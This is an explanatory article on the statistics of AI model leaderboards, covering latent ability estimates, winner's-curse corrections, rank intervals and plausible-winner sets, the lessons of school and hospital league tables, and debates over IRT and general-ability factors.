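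- Nine benchmarks: 3.2 / (3.2 + 1.5/9 + 0.8 + 1.6/9) = 0.74

With nine benchmarks, most of the remaining error is the 0.8 from scaffolds. Running everything in a second scaffold would halve that 0.8 and raise the result to about 0.83.

Adding more benchmarks helps only when we want to rank models overall. If we want to rank them for customer service, adding programming contests doesn't help. The quality of the benchmarks also matters, and leaving out CORE-Bench Hard reduced reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark.

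A second dataset, the Harbor Index, showed the same general pattern. Shi and colleagues built it by selecting 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks and checking them for faults. It covers nine models and four scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues could use only the 13 benchmarks with at least three tasks, so the dataset is weak support for the pattern.

Testing on several benchmarks need not cost more. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for the full set. Their prices come from HAL, and Liu found that its software had counted some model calls twice. In the 133 runs Liu could check, the double counting inflated the total cost by 36.5%, so the dollar amounts are probably too high.

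### How the order changes

The joint analysis also gives each model an adjusted ability on each benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, the adjusted ranking was close to the published one, with about 7% of model pairs switching order (Kendall coefficient 0.86). On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web searches, about 26% of pairs switched (coefficient 0.48). Some models moved from one quarter of the ranking to another.

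The adjusted ranks have wide intervals, and many neighbouring models have close to a 50% chance of being in the right order because the models are so tightly packed. Consistent differences between models have a standard deviation of about 0.78 on the log-odds scale. If 54 models follow a bell curve with that spread, neighbours in the middle are about 0.04 apart. At a reliability of 0.75, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 0.55, so the chance of having two such neighbours in the right order is about 53%.

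### Agreement with outside benchmarks

If the adjustment removes error, the adjusted order should also match results on other benchmarks better than the raw order does. Hardy and colleagues compared both the overall latent estimate and the plain average HAL score of each model with its results on four benchmarks not used for the estimates. Two of the four resemble HAL benchmarks, so for those they first removed the related HAL benchmark and re-estimated the abilities.

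| Outside benchmark | Models | Kendall coefficient, mean scores | Kendall coefficient, latent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| Average | | 0.463 | 0.789 |

The latent estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but six models form only 15 pairs, so a few pairs can produce a large difference. On τ²-bench, which has the largest gap in the table, the latent estimates put 14 pairs in the right order and the mean scores put 10, a difference of four pairs. On BFCL and Terminal-Bench, the gap is three pairs.

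The 95% intervals of the two methods overlap on every benchmark, and all four intervals for the difference between the methods include zero or end at it. A combined analysis of 52 results gave 0.632 for latent estimates and 0.430 for mean scores, again with overlapping intervals. Many of those results concern the same models, so they provide less evidence than 52 independent results would.

The mean score is also a weak baseline on this leaderboard. Only nine of the 54 models were tested on all nine benchmarks, and every model solved less than 10% of SciCode, a test of scientific programming. A model that wasn't tested on SciCode can therefore have a higher average than an equally good one that was. The latent estimates correct for this, so part of their advantage may come from that correction rather than from separating models and scaffolds. Comparing them with an average adjusted only for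 benchmark difficulty would show how much the rest of the statistical model adds.

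## How can the uncertainty of a rank be stated?

A model's rank depends on every model in the table, so a standard error beside each score doesn't show how secure the rank is. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, give an example of three imaginary clinics with success rates of 4%, 5% and 6% and 95% intervals of 3–5%, 3–7% and 3–10%. The intervals overlap heavily, but they don't show how likely the third clinic is to be the best. To estimate that, the researchers drew a plausible true rate for each clinic from a bell curve, ranked the three draws, and repeated this 10,000 times. The third clinic came top in 70% of the repetitions, the second in 21% and the first in 9%.

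Separate error bars are also calculated as if we had chosen a model before seeing the scores, but on a leaderboard we usually look at the top model because its score was high.

### The winner's curse

Suppose ten models are equally accurate, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.8 points. On average, the highest score will be about 2.8 points above the models' true accuracy. With 100 such models, it will be about 4.5 points above. This happens because picking the highest score selects for good luck, even though each score is unbiased on its own. Economists call this the winner's curse, after companies that won auctions for oil fields by overestimating what the fields were worth.

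Real models differ in ability and tend to fail on the same tasks, so the effect is usually smaller. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The winner scored 51.5% on average, about 1.2 points above its true accuracy, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true gap was 10 points, the better model almost always won, and the winner's average score was close to its true accuracy.

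The same selection affects the rest of the table. Among equally good models, those near the top have mostly been lucky and those near the bottom unlucky.

### Correcting the top score

Ideally, we would rerun the whole leaderboard on many fresh sets of tasks and see how far the winner's score usually falls. The bootstrap imitates this by drawing tasks at random from the ones we have, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. For SWE-bench Verified, with its 173 entries and 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation in four steps:

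1. Draw 268 tasks, keeping all 173 results for each task together, and rank the entries on them.
2. Take the entry in first place and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the 268.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500) = 0.73, because chance differences are larger on 268 tasks than on 500.

The correction for first place is 1.12 points. Two entries tie for first at 79.2%, so the researchers averaged the corrections for first and second place. Subtracting that average, 0.90 points, gives both entries 78.3%.

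Because of near-ties, they drew fewer tasks than the benchmark has. Suppose two models are equally good, but one leads by a point through luck. An ordinary bootstrap draws 500 tasks and counts that lead as a real difference, so the lucky model wins too often and the estimated inflation is too small. Smaller draws add noise, which makes the accidental lead matter less, but draws that are too small also hide real differences.

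Theory doesn't determine the best number of tasks to draw from a benchmark of 500, but drawing 12 instead of 268 would raise the first-place correction from 1.12 to 1.91 points. In simulations with known abilities, the rule that gives 268 was close to the most accurate choice unless all the models were exactly tied.

An inflation of 0.9 points is large compared with the usual margin of a new record. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new state of the art only when their lead exceeds the estimated inflation. That threshold is still well below the lead of about 3 points that the earlier paired comparison required.

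### Rank probabilities and tiers

The same 5,000 draws show how often each entry lands in each place. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. To get an 80% interval for an entry's rank, the researchers cut off the most extreme tenth of its places at each end:

| Place | Entry | Score | Corrected score | 80% interval for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
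| 1–2 | live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 1–2 | Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 3 | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| 4 | live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2–13 |
| 5–7 | Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–15 |

They then grouped the entries into tiers, starting from the top and adding entries to a tier as long as all its intervals shared at least one place. The first 13 intervals all include sixth place, so those 13 entries form the top tier. The table has 15 tiers. Wider intervals make the top tier larger, with 24 entries at 95% and 29 at 99%.

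The 30.5% is an estimate of how often that entry would lead on a new set of tasks, not the probability that it is truly the best. It comes from draws of 268 tasks, where chance differences are about 37% larger than on 500. The researchers could scale the score correction back to 500 tasks, but they can't rescale a rank that way, so the rank intervals are probably too wide for well-separated entries.

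The 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects, and an entry may do well on a whole project. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from one project shift together, the first-place correction barely changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. The third-placed entry became the most likely leader, at 33.8%. This test also used the smaller noise of a full 500-task benchmark, which alone narrows the intervals, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from grouping the tasks.

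### Fourteen benchmarks and a check on held-out tasks

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The first-place correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. On 12, the top tier contained more than one model. Some of the snapshots date from 2024 and 2025, so the results describe how leaderboards behave rather than who leads them now. The table shows seven of the 14:

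| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected score | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 65.93% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67% | 71.17% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 78.30% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83% | 77.29% | 3 |
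| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 98.07% | 1 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the two largest corrections. If the top models are exactly tied, the inflation shrinks with more tasks at the same rate as a standard error. At that rate, reducing the first-place inflation on SWE-bench Verified to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks.

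To check the correction, the researchers randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half. They used one half to rank the models and estimate the inflation, then scored the winner on the other, held-out half. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points on average across the 14 benchmarks. After the correction, the difference was 0.73 points. Both figures are for half-sized benchmarks, where the winner's curse is stronger than on the full ones.

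The correction reduced the average error on 12 of the 14 benchmarks and slightly increased it on the other two, Tau2-Bench telecom and the pooled LiveBench tasks. Both have a clear leader whose score needed little correction. On LiveBench instruction following, the correction removed only 4.6 of the 7.8 points of error.

Removing the average bias doesn't make an individual score precise. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of the winner's score, which also includes ordinary noise, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55.

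### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

We can also build an interval for a rank directly from comparisons between pairs of models. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, test each model against every other one on the same items. With M models, the interval for one of them runs from

best plausible place = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

to

worst plausible place = M − number of models that are significantly worse

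Running more tests raises the chance of a false result, so they use Holm's procedure, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. For a 95% interval, each end gets an error rate of 2.5%. If there are four rivals, the one with the clearest lead counts as better only if its p-value is at most 0.025/4. The p-value is the chance of seeing a lead at least that large if the rival were not really better. The thresholds for the next three rivals are 0.025/3, 0.025/2 and 0.025. The procedure stops at the first rival whose p-value is above its threshold.

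Suppose five models take the same 500 tasks and, for simplicity, every gap has a standard error of 1.5 points. The four thresholds then correspond to gaps of about 3.7, 3.6, 3.4 and 2.9 points:

| Model | Score | Significantly better models | Significantly worse models | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | None | D, E | 1–3 |
| B | 79.0% | None | E | 1–4 |
| C | 77.0% | None | E | 1–4 |
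| D | 75.6% | A | E | 2–4 |
| E | 70.0% | A, B, C, D | None | 5 |

Model A leads E by 10 points and D by 4.4, and both gaps are significant. Its 3.0-point lead over C is below the 3.4 required at that step, so A's interval includes third place. In a single test, where 2.9 points is enough, C would have counted as significantly worse and A's interval would have been 1–2. The threshold is higher here because the correction accounts for A's four comparisons.

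Each interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rank of a model that we chose in advance. As Neuhof and Benjamini point out, this guarantee doesn't extend to a model we picked because of its rank. The winner's curse therefore affects rank intervals too. Someone who chooses a model after looking at the table needs simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% chance of all containing the true ranks and are usually wider.

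The method also works with votes. In Chatbot Arena data on 45 models, the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained only first place, and the interval for the second-place model was 2–7. About half of the intervals matched those the arena reports, and most of the others were wider than the arena's.

### Predicting the rank on a new benchmark

The intervals so far concern one benchmark. To estimate where a model would rank on another, Neuhof and Benjamini build a prediction interval from its rank intervals on the benchmarks where it has already been tested.

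Suppose Model A has taken seven benchmarks, with rank intervals of 1–3, 1–2, 1–1, 2–4, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–5. Sorted from lowest to highest, the best plausible ranks are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the worst plausible ranks are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5. One version of the method takes the second number from the first list and the sixth from the second, so the predicted interval for an eighth benchmark is 1–4. This interval excludes last place, which was plausible for A on only one benchmark.

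This works because, if all eight benchmarks are random draws from the same population, the new one is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. The chance that its best plausible place is below the second-lowest of the other seven is at most 2/8, and the same limit applies at the other end. The prediction therefore has at least a 50% chance of being right, or 45% after allowing 5% for errors in the rank intervals.

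A guarantee of 45% is weak, although the intervals usually did much better in simulations. The method's formula requires at least 39 benchmarks for a 90% guarantee with the same 5% allowance. With only six benchmarks, as on the Open LLM Leaderboard, we could guarantee at most about 66%, even if the prediction covered every place in all six intervals.

Adding items narrows a prediction interval only up to a point, because a model's true rank varies from subject to subject. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In macroeconomics, the models fell into clear groups, while in abstract algebra the data could not separate any of them. Their *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that people should take this variation into account when choosing the best model.

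Two models can have the same prediction interval for different reasons. CatBoost and RealMLP had the same overall prediction interval on TabArena, a leaderboard for predictions from tables of data. CatBoost's rank intervals were wide on most datasets, while RealMLP's were narrow on some and wide on others. A user with a particular kind of data would learn more from the separate intervals than from the overall one.

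### What happens when models are tied

If three models are equally good and better than all the others, there is no fact about which is first. Neuhof and Benjamini treat the true rank of each as the whole range from 1 to 3, and count an interval as correct only if it contains all of it. They simulated many leaderboards and compared their intervals with those of an ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many items as the benchmark has:

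| | Correct without ties | Correct with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 98% | 66% |
| Pairwise tests | 99.9% | 98% |

The bootstrap intervals fail because they centre on the order in which the tied models happened to land. The pairwise intervals are wider than necessary, so they contain the true rank more often than they need to.

The 66% doesn't apply directly to the rank intervals for SWE-bench Verified, because Xu and colleagues handle ties by drawing fewer tasks, 268 of 500. This is only a partial remedy, since an accidental lead still has some influence. Their 80% intervals could also fail this test even if the rank probabilities were perfect. Suppose 20 models are tied for the top 20 places, each with a 5% chance of landing in any of them. Cutting off a tenth at each end gives an interval of 2–18, which doesn't contain all of 1–20.

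The interval of 2–18 still describes well where such a model would probably land on new tasks. The pairwise method suits a reader who wants to know how many models are truly better. Neither study measured how often the 80% intervals contain the true rank. This uncertainty affects the tiers less, because the intervals of tied models only need to overlap at one rank.

### Which models could be the best?

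Many readers only want to know which model is best, and answering that takes fewer comparisons than ranking every model. A method called multiple comparisons with the best gives a set of plausible winners. It removes a model from the set only if some other model is clearly better.

We can apply a simple version to the five models above. We remove the best model by mistake only if one of its four rivals clearly beats it by chance. If each of these four comparisons has an error rate of 1.25%, the chance of this mistake is at most 5%. An error rate of 1.25% corresponds to a threshold of 2.24 standard errors, or about 3.4 points. D trails A by 4.4 points and drops out, but B and C are within the threshold, so the plausible winners are A, B and C. More refined versions use the correlations between models to find a smaller threshold.

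*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) tested such a method, using a paired bootstrap, on simulated data that imitate the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was truly the best model in only 0% to 58% of the simulations, depending on the benchmark. The 95% sets of plausible winners contained 8 to 35 models and included the true best model at least 95% of the time.

Users can lose little accuracy even if a leaderboard often ranks the wrong model first. In the example with two models half a point apart, the worse one won 43% of the time, but choosing the winner gave an average accuracy only 0.2 points lower than always choosing the better model. A set of 35 plausible winners may mean that many models are about equally good, in which case a user could reasonably choose the cheapest. It may also mean that the benchmark is too small to detect real differences. We can't distinguish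 these cases from the size of the set, but we could from intervals for the gaps between scores.

### Schools and hospitals had this problem first

In the 1990s, British newspapers ranked schools by exam results and hospitals by death rates. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) warned that ranks are especially sensitive to chance and proposed publishing intervals for them. They obtained the intervals by simulation, as in the example of the three clinics.

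Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also used error bars that readers can compare by eye. Suppose two independent scores have the same standard error. Their difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors. If each bar extends 1.39 standard errors on either side of the score, the difference is significant if and only if the bars don't overlap. The usual bars of 1.96 standard errors can overlap even when the difference is significant. In a sample of 75 schools and colleges, after adjusting for pupils' earlier results, about two thirds of all pairs had overlapping bars. They concluded that such a table could help to pick out extreme schools for a closer look, but not to give a final judgment on any of them.

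Marshall and Spiegelhalter found the same problem in real data on 52 fertility clinics. Eighteen clinics had success rates clearly different from the national average, but only one could be placed confidently in the bottom quarter of the ranking and only five in the top quarter. One clinic that had treated 1,315 cases ranked 25th from the bottom, with an interval from 15th to 36th. Another fell 22 places in a year, although the change in its success rate was not statistically significant.

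Later work on schools reached similar conclusions. According to Public Finance, George Leckie and Harvey Goldstein argued that the tables could separate very few schools from the average in either direction. They also found that past results were an imprecise guide to future ones, according to tutor2u's *school league tables*. In *Measuring success*, Foley and Goldstein (2012) recommended that league tables carry prominent "health warnings".

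Statisticians have since developed a more formal theory. Sture Holm proved in 2013 that intervals based on counting significant differences have the stated accuracy, and Neuhof and Benjamini build on that proof. In 2024, Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm published methods for stating the uncertainty of ranks and applied them to neighbourhoods and to countries' school results. That year, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also published a method for estimating the true value of whichever option ranked first.

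AI leaderboards have two advantages over schools. All models can take the same items, which makes comparisons more precise, and an operator can add more items, while a small school can't add pupils to last year's class.

### What the intervals take as given

Resampling items shows how a ranking might change with other items of the same kind, assuming that the benchmarks are the right ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the standard errors given earlier were 0.7 points for items alone and 4.2 points for performance on six other similar benchmarks, so an interval based only on items would be about a sixth as wide.

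Resampling also misses errors that all the items share, such as the effect of a fixed question format. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found that small changes like reordering the answer options moved models by up to eight places.

The methods also count only published entries, but Singh and colleagues found that some companies test many private variants on Chatbot Arena before publishing. The bootstrap can estimate how much the best of 173 published entries benefits from luck. If some of those entries are themselves the best of many private variants, their scores contain extra luck that the correction does not remove.

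Finally, the usual intervals assume that the recorded results are a fair sample. Huang, Shen and colleagues showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* that removing a specific 0.003% of an arena's votes could change which model came first. Random resampling doesn't measure this risk because it would rarely remove exactly those votes, but someone trying to manipulate the ranking could target them.

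## Should capability claims rest on latent estimates with intervals?

An interval shows how far chance could have moved a score or a rank. A developer who claims that one model is more capable than another also has to decide which quantity to put the interval around. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on a theory of what capability is, and should state it. The case for using latent estimates goes further, in four steps:

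1. A claim about capability reaches beyond the items that a model has answered.
2. Differences in raw scores mix ability with the choice of items, with skills that help on only one benchmark, and with the make-up of the pool of models.
3. A measurement model can separate these influences and state how much uncertainty remains.
4. Claims about capability should therefore give the measurement model's estimate and its interval.

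This case is strong for claims that reach across different tests and weaker for claims about a single task.

### How far does the claim reach?

A company that wants a model to sort its invoices can try each candidate on 500 of its own invoices and buy the one that gets the most right. The company cares about accuracy on that task, and a latent scale would only add assumptions.

Even so, the company is making an inference, because next month's invoices will be different. NIST, the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions) in *New Report* (2026). The two need different intervals. The earlier variance formula for repeated attempts applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the term for differences in question difficulty drops out because the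 questions are fixed.

Suppose a model attempts 500 questions four times each, and its chances of answering them correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard error is then 0.9 percentage points for its accuracy on those questions (benchmark accuracy) and 1.6 points for its accuracy on similar questions (generalized accuracy). One model can therefore be clearly better than another on the benchmark even when we can't tell which would do better on similar questions.

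Neither claim requires a latent ability, but latent estimates become useful when models have been tested on different items. If half the models took an old version of a test and half took a harder new one, we can't compare their percentages. But if the versions share some items, an IRT model can use those items to put both groups on one scale.

Jo and Wilson discuss two views that favour simpler scores. The first is that benchmarks are mainly tools for quick development, so accuracy is good enough if it roughly tracks what developers see in practice. They accept this use, but note that people often reuse the scores to make claims about general progress, which need more justification. The second is that a benchmark should predict real outcomes, such as deployment failures or user satisfaction. They agree that this is the final test, and add that a theory of capability helps explain what a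 score can predict.

On agent benchmarks, latent estimates matched outside results better than mean scores did, but the comparison included too few models to be conclusive.

### When an average is good enough

The second step overstates the effect of the model pool, since adding or removing other models doesn't change the difference between two models' plain averages. Latent estimates depend more on the pool because their item parameters are estimated from it.

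If all items discriminate equally, as the Rasch model assumes, estimated ability depends only on the number of correct answers, so ranking by ability gives the same order as ranking by accuracy.

The two rankings should also agree on a long test whose items discriminate unequally, if a single ability explains the answers. As long as every item's discrimination is positive, a more able model is more likely to answer each item correctly, so its expected accuracy is higher. If the rankings disagree, either the disagreement is due to chance and a longer test would remove it, or the models differ in more than one ability.

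An average is therefore good enough when all models have taken the same long test, the gap between their scores is several times its standard error, and the average's weights suit the claim. Jo and Wilson found that accuracy and estimated ability generally ranked their seven models in the same order. The latent estimates also separated some models that accuracy could not, and needed fewer questions.

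### Accuracy and ability are different targets

Most reported scores rest on classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The true score is the model's average performance on questions of this kind. In IRT, ability is instead a number in a formula for the chance of a correct answer. Jo and Wilson stress that these are different quantities, so an ability estimate is not simply a more precise version of accuracy.

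In one experiment, a Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, a word-category puzzle and a test of spotting sarcasm. Its estimated ability was higher on the puzzle because the puzzle's questions were harder. Accuracy is the right number for predicting how often the model will succeed, while estimated ability accounts for the difficulty of the questions.

The choice can also change which of two models ranks first. Suppose a hospital tests two assistants on 90 routine questions and 10 about drug allergies. Models that do well on the routine questions are hardly better than others on allergies, so the routine items have a discrimination of 1 and the allergy items only 0.1:

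| | Routine questions solved | Allergy questions solved | Accuracy | Score weighted by discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 89% | 80.9 |
| Model B | 85 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 87% | 85.2 |

A has the higher accuracy, but B gets the higher ability estimate because the allergy questions barely count towards it. The hospital would probably prefer A. One ability estimate per model also isn't enough to describe these results, because with a discrimination of 0.1 the formula gives both models almost the same chance of getting an allergy question right, which doesn't fit 9 correct answers against 2. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would be more useful than either overall score.

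### How much depends on the chosen model

The third step assumes that a measurement model recovers something about the AI models, but part of its output is set by convention. Shifting or stretching the ability scale does not change the measurement model's predictions, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also points out.

We can even stretch the scale unevenly. If we replace each ability θ with e^θ and rewrite the formula to match, three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 now have abilities of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The gaps are no longer equal, but the order and every predicted chance of success are unchanged. We therefore can't conclude from the answers alone that one gap in ability is "twice as large" as another.

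With several abilities, the directions of the axes can also be arbitrary. Suppose an item depends equally on abilities x and y, so that the chance of solving it is σ(x + y). If we define new abilities u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, the chance becomes σ(√2·u). The item now depends on one ability instead of two, though every prediction is the same. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists this kind of rotation as a remaining theoretical challenge for its method. In the bifactor model, researchers prevent free rotation by specifying in advance which items each factor can affect, so the axes depend on how they grouped the items.

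Different theories can also lead to different conclusions. Jo and Wilson fitted two statistical models of separate skills to the same answers, and one gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning. That model included an extra skill, world knowledge, which could partly account for poor results on movie recommendations. In the other model, those results could be explained only by a lower score for social reasoning.

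The usual assumption that abilities follow a bell curve is also doubtful when many entries are fine-tunes of a few base models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* cites simulations in which departures from a bell curve make reliable IRT harder.

An average involves similar choices, such as weighting all items equally, but a measurement model makes predictions that we can check. Jo and Wilson recommend repeating an analysis under other plausible theories and explaining any discrepancies. Conclusions about order or about chances of success on specified items often change less from one theory to another than conclusions about distances on the scale.

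### Does a bifactor model exaggerate general ability?

The general factor can include anything that makes answers on different benchmarks correlate. Suppose items from different benchmarks correlate at 0.36. If they all load equally on the general factor, each loading is √0.36 = 0.6, and the factor accounts for 36% of the variance in each item. But if 0.10 of the correlation comes from a shared answer format, ability accounts for only 26%, and the loading should be about 0.51. Because the bifactor model has no separate factor for format, it overstates the share of variance due to general ability by more than a third.

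Bifactor models overstate the general factor in human data, but Hardy and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether this also happens with language models. They warn that a good fit doesn't show that the factors are real features of the language models, since the meaning of the general factor depends on the test items and the testing procedure.

Running the same questions as multiple choice and as written answers would help to settle this. If a model's advantage disappears when it has to write the answer, that part of g reflected the format. Until someone runs this test, g is better described as whatever these six benchmarks have in common than as general intelligence.

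### Is the general factor only model size?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Othniel Kearns at Oxford, argues that a general factor may be a stand-in for model size. Factor analysis infers shared factors from correlations between scores. Suppose two tasks need unrelated skills, but scores on each correlate at 0.7 with size. The scores will then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a statistical model that omits size will attribute this correlation to a shared ability.

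Kearns tested the idea on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 BBH tasks. In an ordinary five-factor model, one factor dominated, accounting for 72% of the variance that the five factors explained. Model size accounted for 47% of the variation between models on that factor.

Observational scaling laws, a rival approach, summarise benchmark scores by their principal components, the weighted sums that capture the most variance. The first component again explained most of the variance and correlated with model size. This method also has no term for measurement error, so quirks of a single task, such as confusing instructions, can affect the estimated capabilities.

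Kearns's structured capabilities model combines size with measurement error:

capability = w × log(parameters) + remainder

transformed score = weighted sum of capabilities + error for that task

Each of the five capabilities has its own w, so size can matter more for some than for others. The transformation removes the accuracy expected from random guessing and turns S-shaped relationships between ability and accuracy into straight lines. The design resembles the latent regression of Hardy and colleagues, but it uses task scores instead of single answers and has no terms for tuning or contributor.

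The results on fit were mixed. Both columns below use transformed scores:

| Measure | Factors without size | Structured model with size | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 | Without size |
| RMSEA, misfit per degree of freedom (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 | Without size |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 | With size |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 | With size |

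The first two measures show how well each version reproduces the correlations in the data. The structured model does slightly worse because it lets size affect the 19 tasks only through the five capabilities. AIC and BIC, where lower is better, fall when a version makes the scores more probable and rise with extra parameters. Size predicts scores well, so including it lowers both. Any other good predictor would also have lowered them, so the drop doesn't prove that the general factor was only size.

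In the structured model, the dominant factor was replaced by three factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that including size showed the general factor to be illusory. However, the version that used transformed scores without size had almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Transforming the scores seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little.

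Other results in the thesis suggest that the shared ability reflects more than parameter count. After Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Parameter count doesn't include how much data a model was trained on, so a fuller measure of scale might explain more of the correlation.

A factor that correlates with size can still be a real capability. Older children do better on reading tests, but the tests still measure reading. If making models larger makes them more able, a valid measure of ability has to rise with size. To show that a factor is only a stand-in for size, we would need to find that it doesn't predict any differences between models of the same size.

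Kearns also tested how well the estimated capabilities predict scores on a hidden task. He estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to the hidden task, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. He repeated this for every task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone, which suggests that the estimated capabilities are not just a stand-in for size.

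The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One task, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of the average advantage. Comparing the two methods task by task gives a stronger test, but the advantage calculated from the published errors is still only about 1.4 times its standard error. All the tasks are multiple-choice tasks from BBH, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of test.

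The three main capabilities look interpretable. One is strongest on counting and reading simple tables, another on sarcasm and causal judgment, and the third, which appears mostly in the largest models, on keeping track of changing situations. Kearns found these capabilities by exploring the data and named none in advance, so they still need testing on other benchmarks.

### One number or a profile?

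A single ability estimate hides a model's strengths and weaknesses just as a composite does. Reporting one estimate per benchmark avoids this, but the separate estimates can be very imprecise. Hardy and colleagues calculated reliabilities from small random sets of items:

| Benchmark | Its ability estimated separately | What remains after removing general ability |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.84 | 0.68 |
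| MATH | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BBH | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| MuSR | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.29 |

If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, a reliability of 0.29 means a standard error of √(1 − 0.29) = 0.84. The 95% interval then extends 1.65 in each direction, making it as wide as the range containing 90% of all models. General ability had a reliability of 0.85 and a standard error of about 0.39.

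More items would narrow these intervals, but the pattern affects how a profile should be reported. Someone who wants to know how good a model is at mathematics needs the estimate in the middle column, which includes general ability. On four of the six benchmarks, small samples provide very little information about the specific abilities in the last column.

### When a narrow interval is misleading

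NIST compared simple averages with mixed models, a family of statistical models related to IRT, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the two methods gave similar estimates, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals because they make more assumptions about the data. If those assumptions are wrong, the narrower intervals may miss the true value more often than the wider ones.

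NIST points out that evaluators can check some of the assumptions. For example, an operator could estimate every model's ability twice, from two random halves of the items. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the two should differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 0.2 = 0.55 for about 95% of models. If the gap is larger for many models, the intervals are too narrow.

This check misses errors that affect both halves, such as those from a faulty marking program. Raw scores contain the same errors, so the remedy is to state beside each interval which sources of error it covers.

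### Should a model lose marks for its group?

Even if a latent estimate is the right quantity to report, a leaderboard operator has to decide whether to adjust it for a model's size, tuning or contributor. Latent regression makes this adjustment by pulling each estimate toward the level expected for models with the same characteristics. Educational surveys do this deliberately, but they don't use the adjusted estimates to grade individual pupils.

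von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, explain the idea with basketball free throws. Players from School A make 50% of their throws on average and players from School B make 70%, and within each school the players' long-run rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. One player from each school makes 60% of their throws in a tryout.

After 10 throws, the School A player's result has a standard error of about 50/√10 = 15.8 points. The weight on the result is 10² / (10² + 15.8²) = 0.29, so the best estimate is 50 + 0.29 × 10 = 52.9%. The same calculation gives 66.8% for the player from School B. The difference shrinks as the players throw more:

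| Throws | Estimate for School A player | Estimate for School B player |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.9% | 66.8% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 61.7% |
| 500 | 59.5% | 60.4% |

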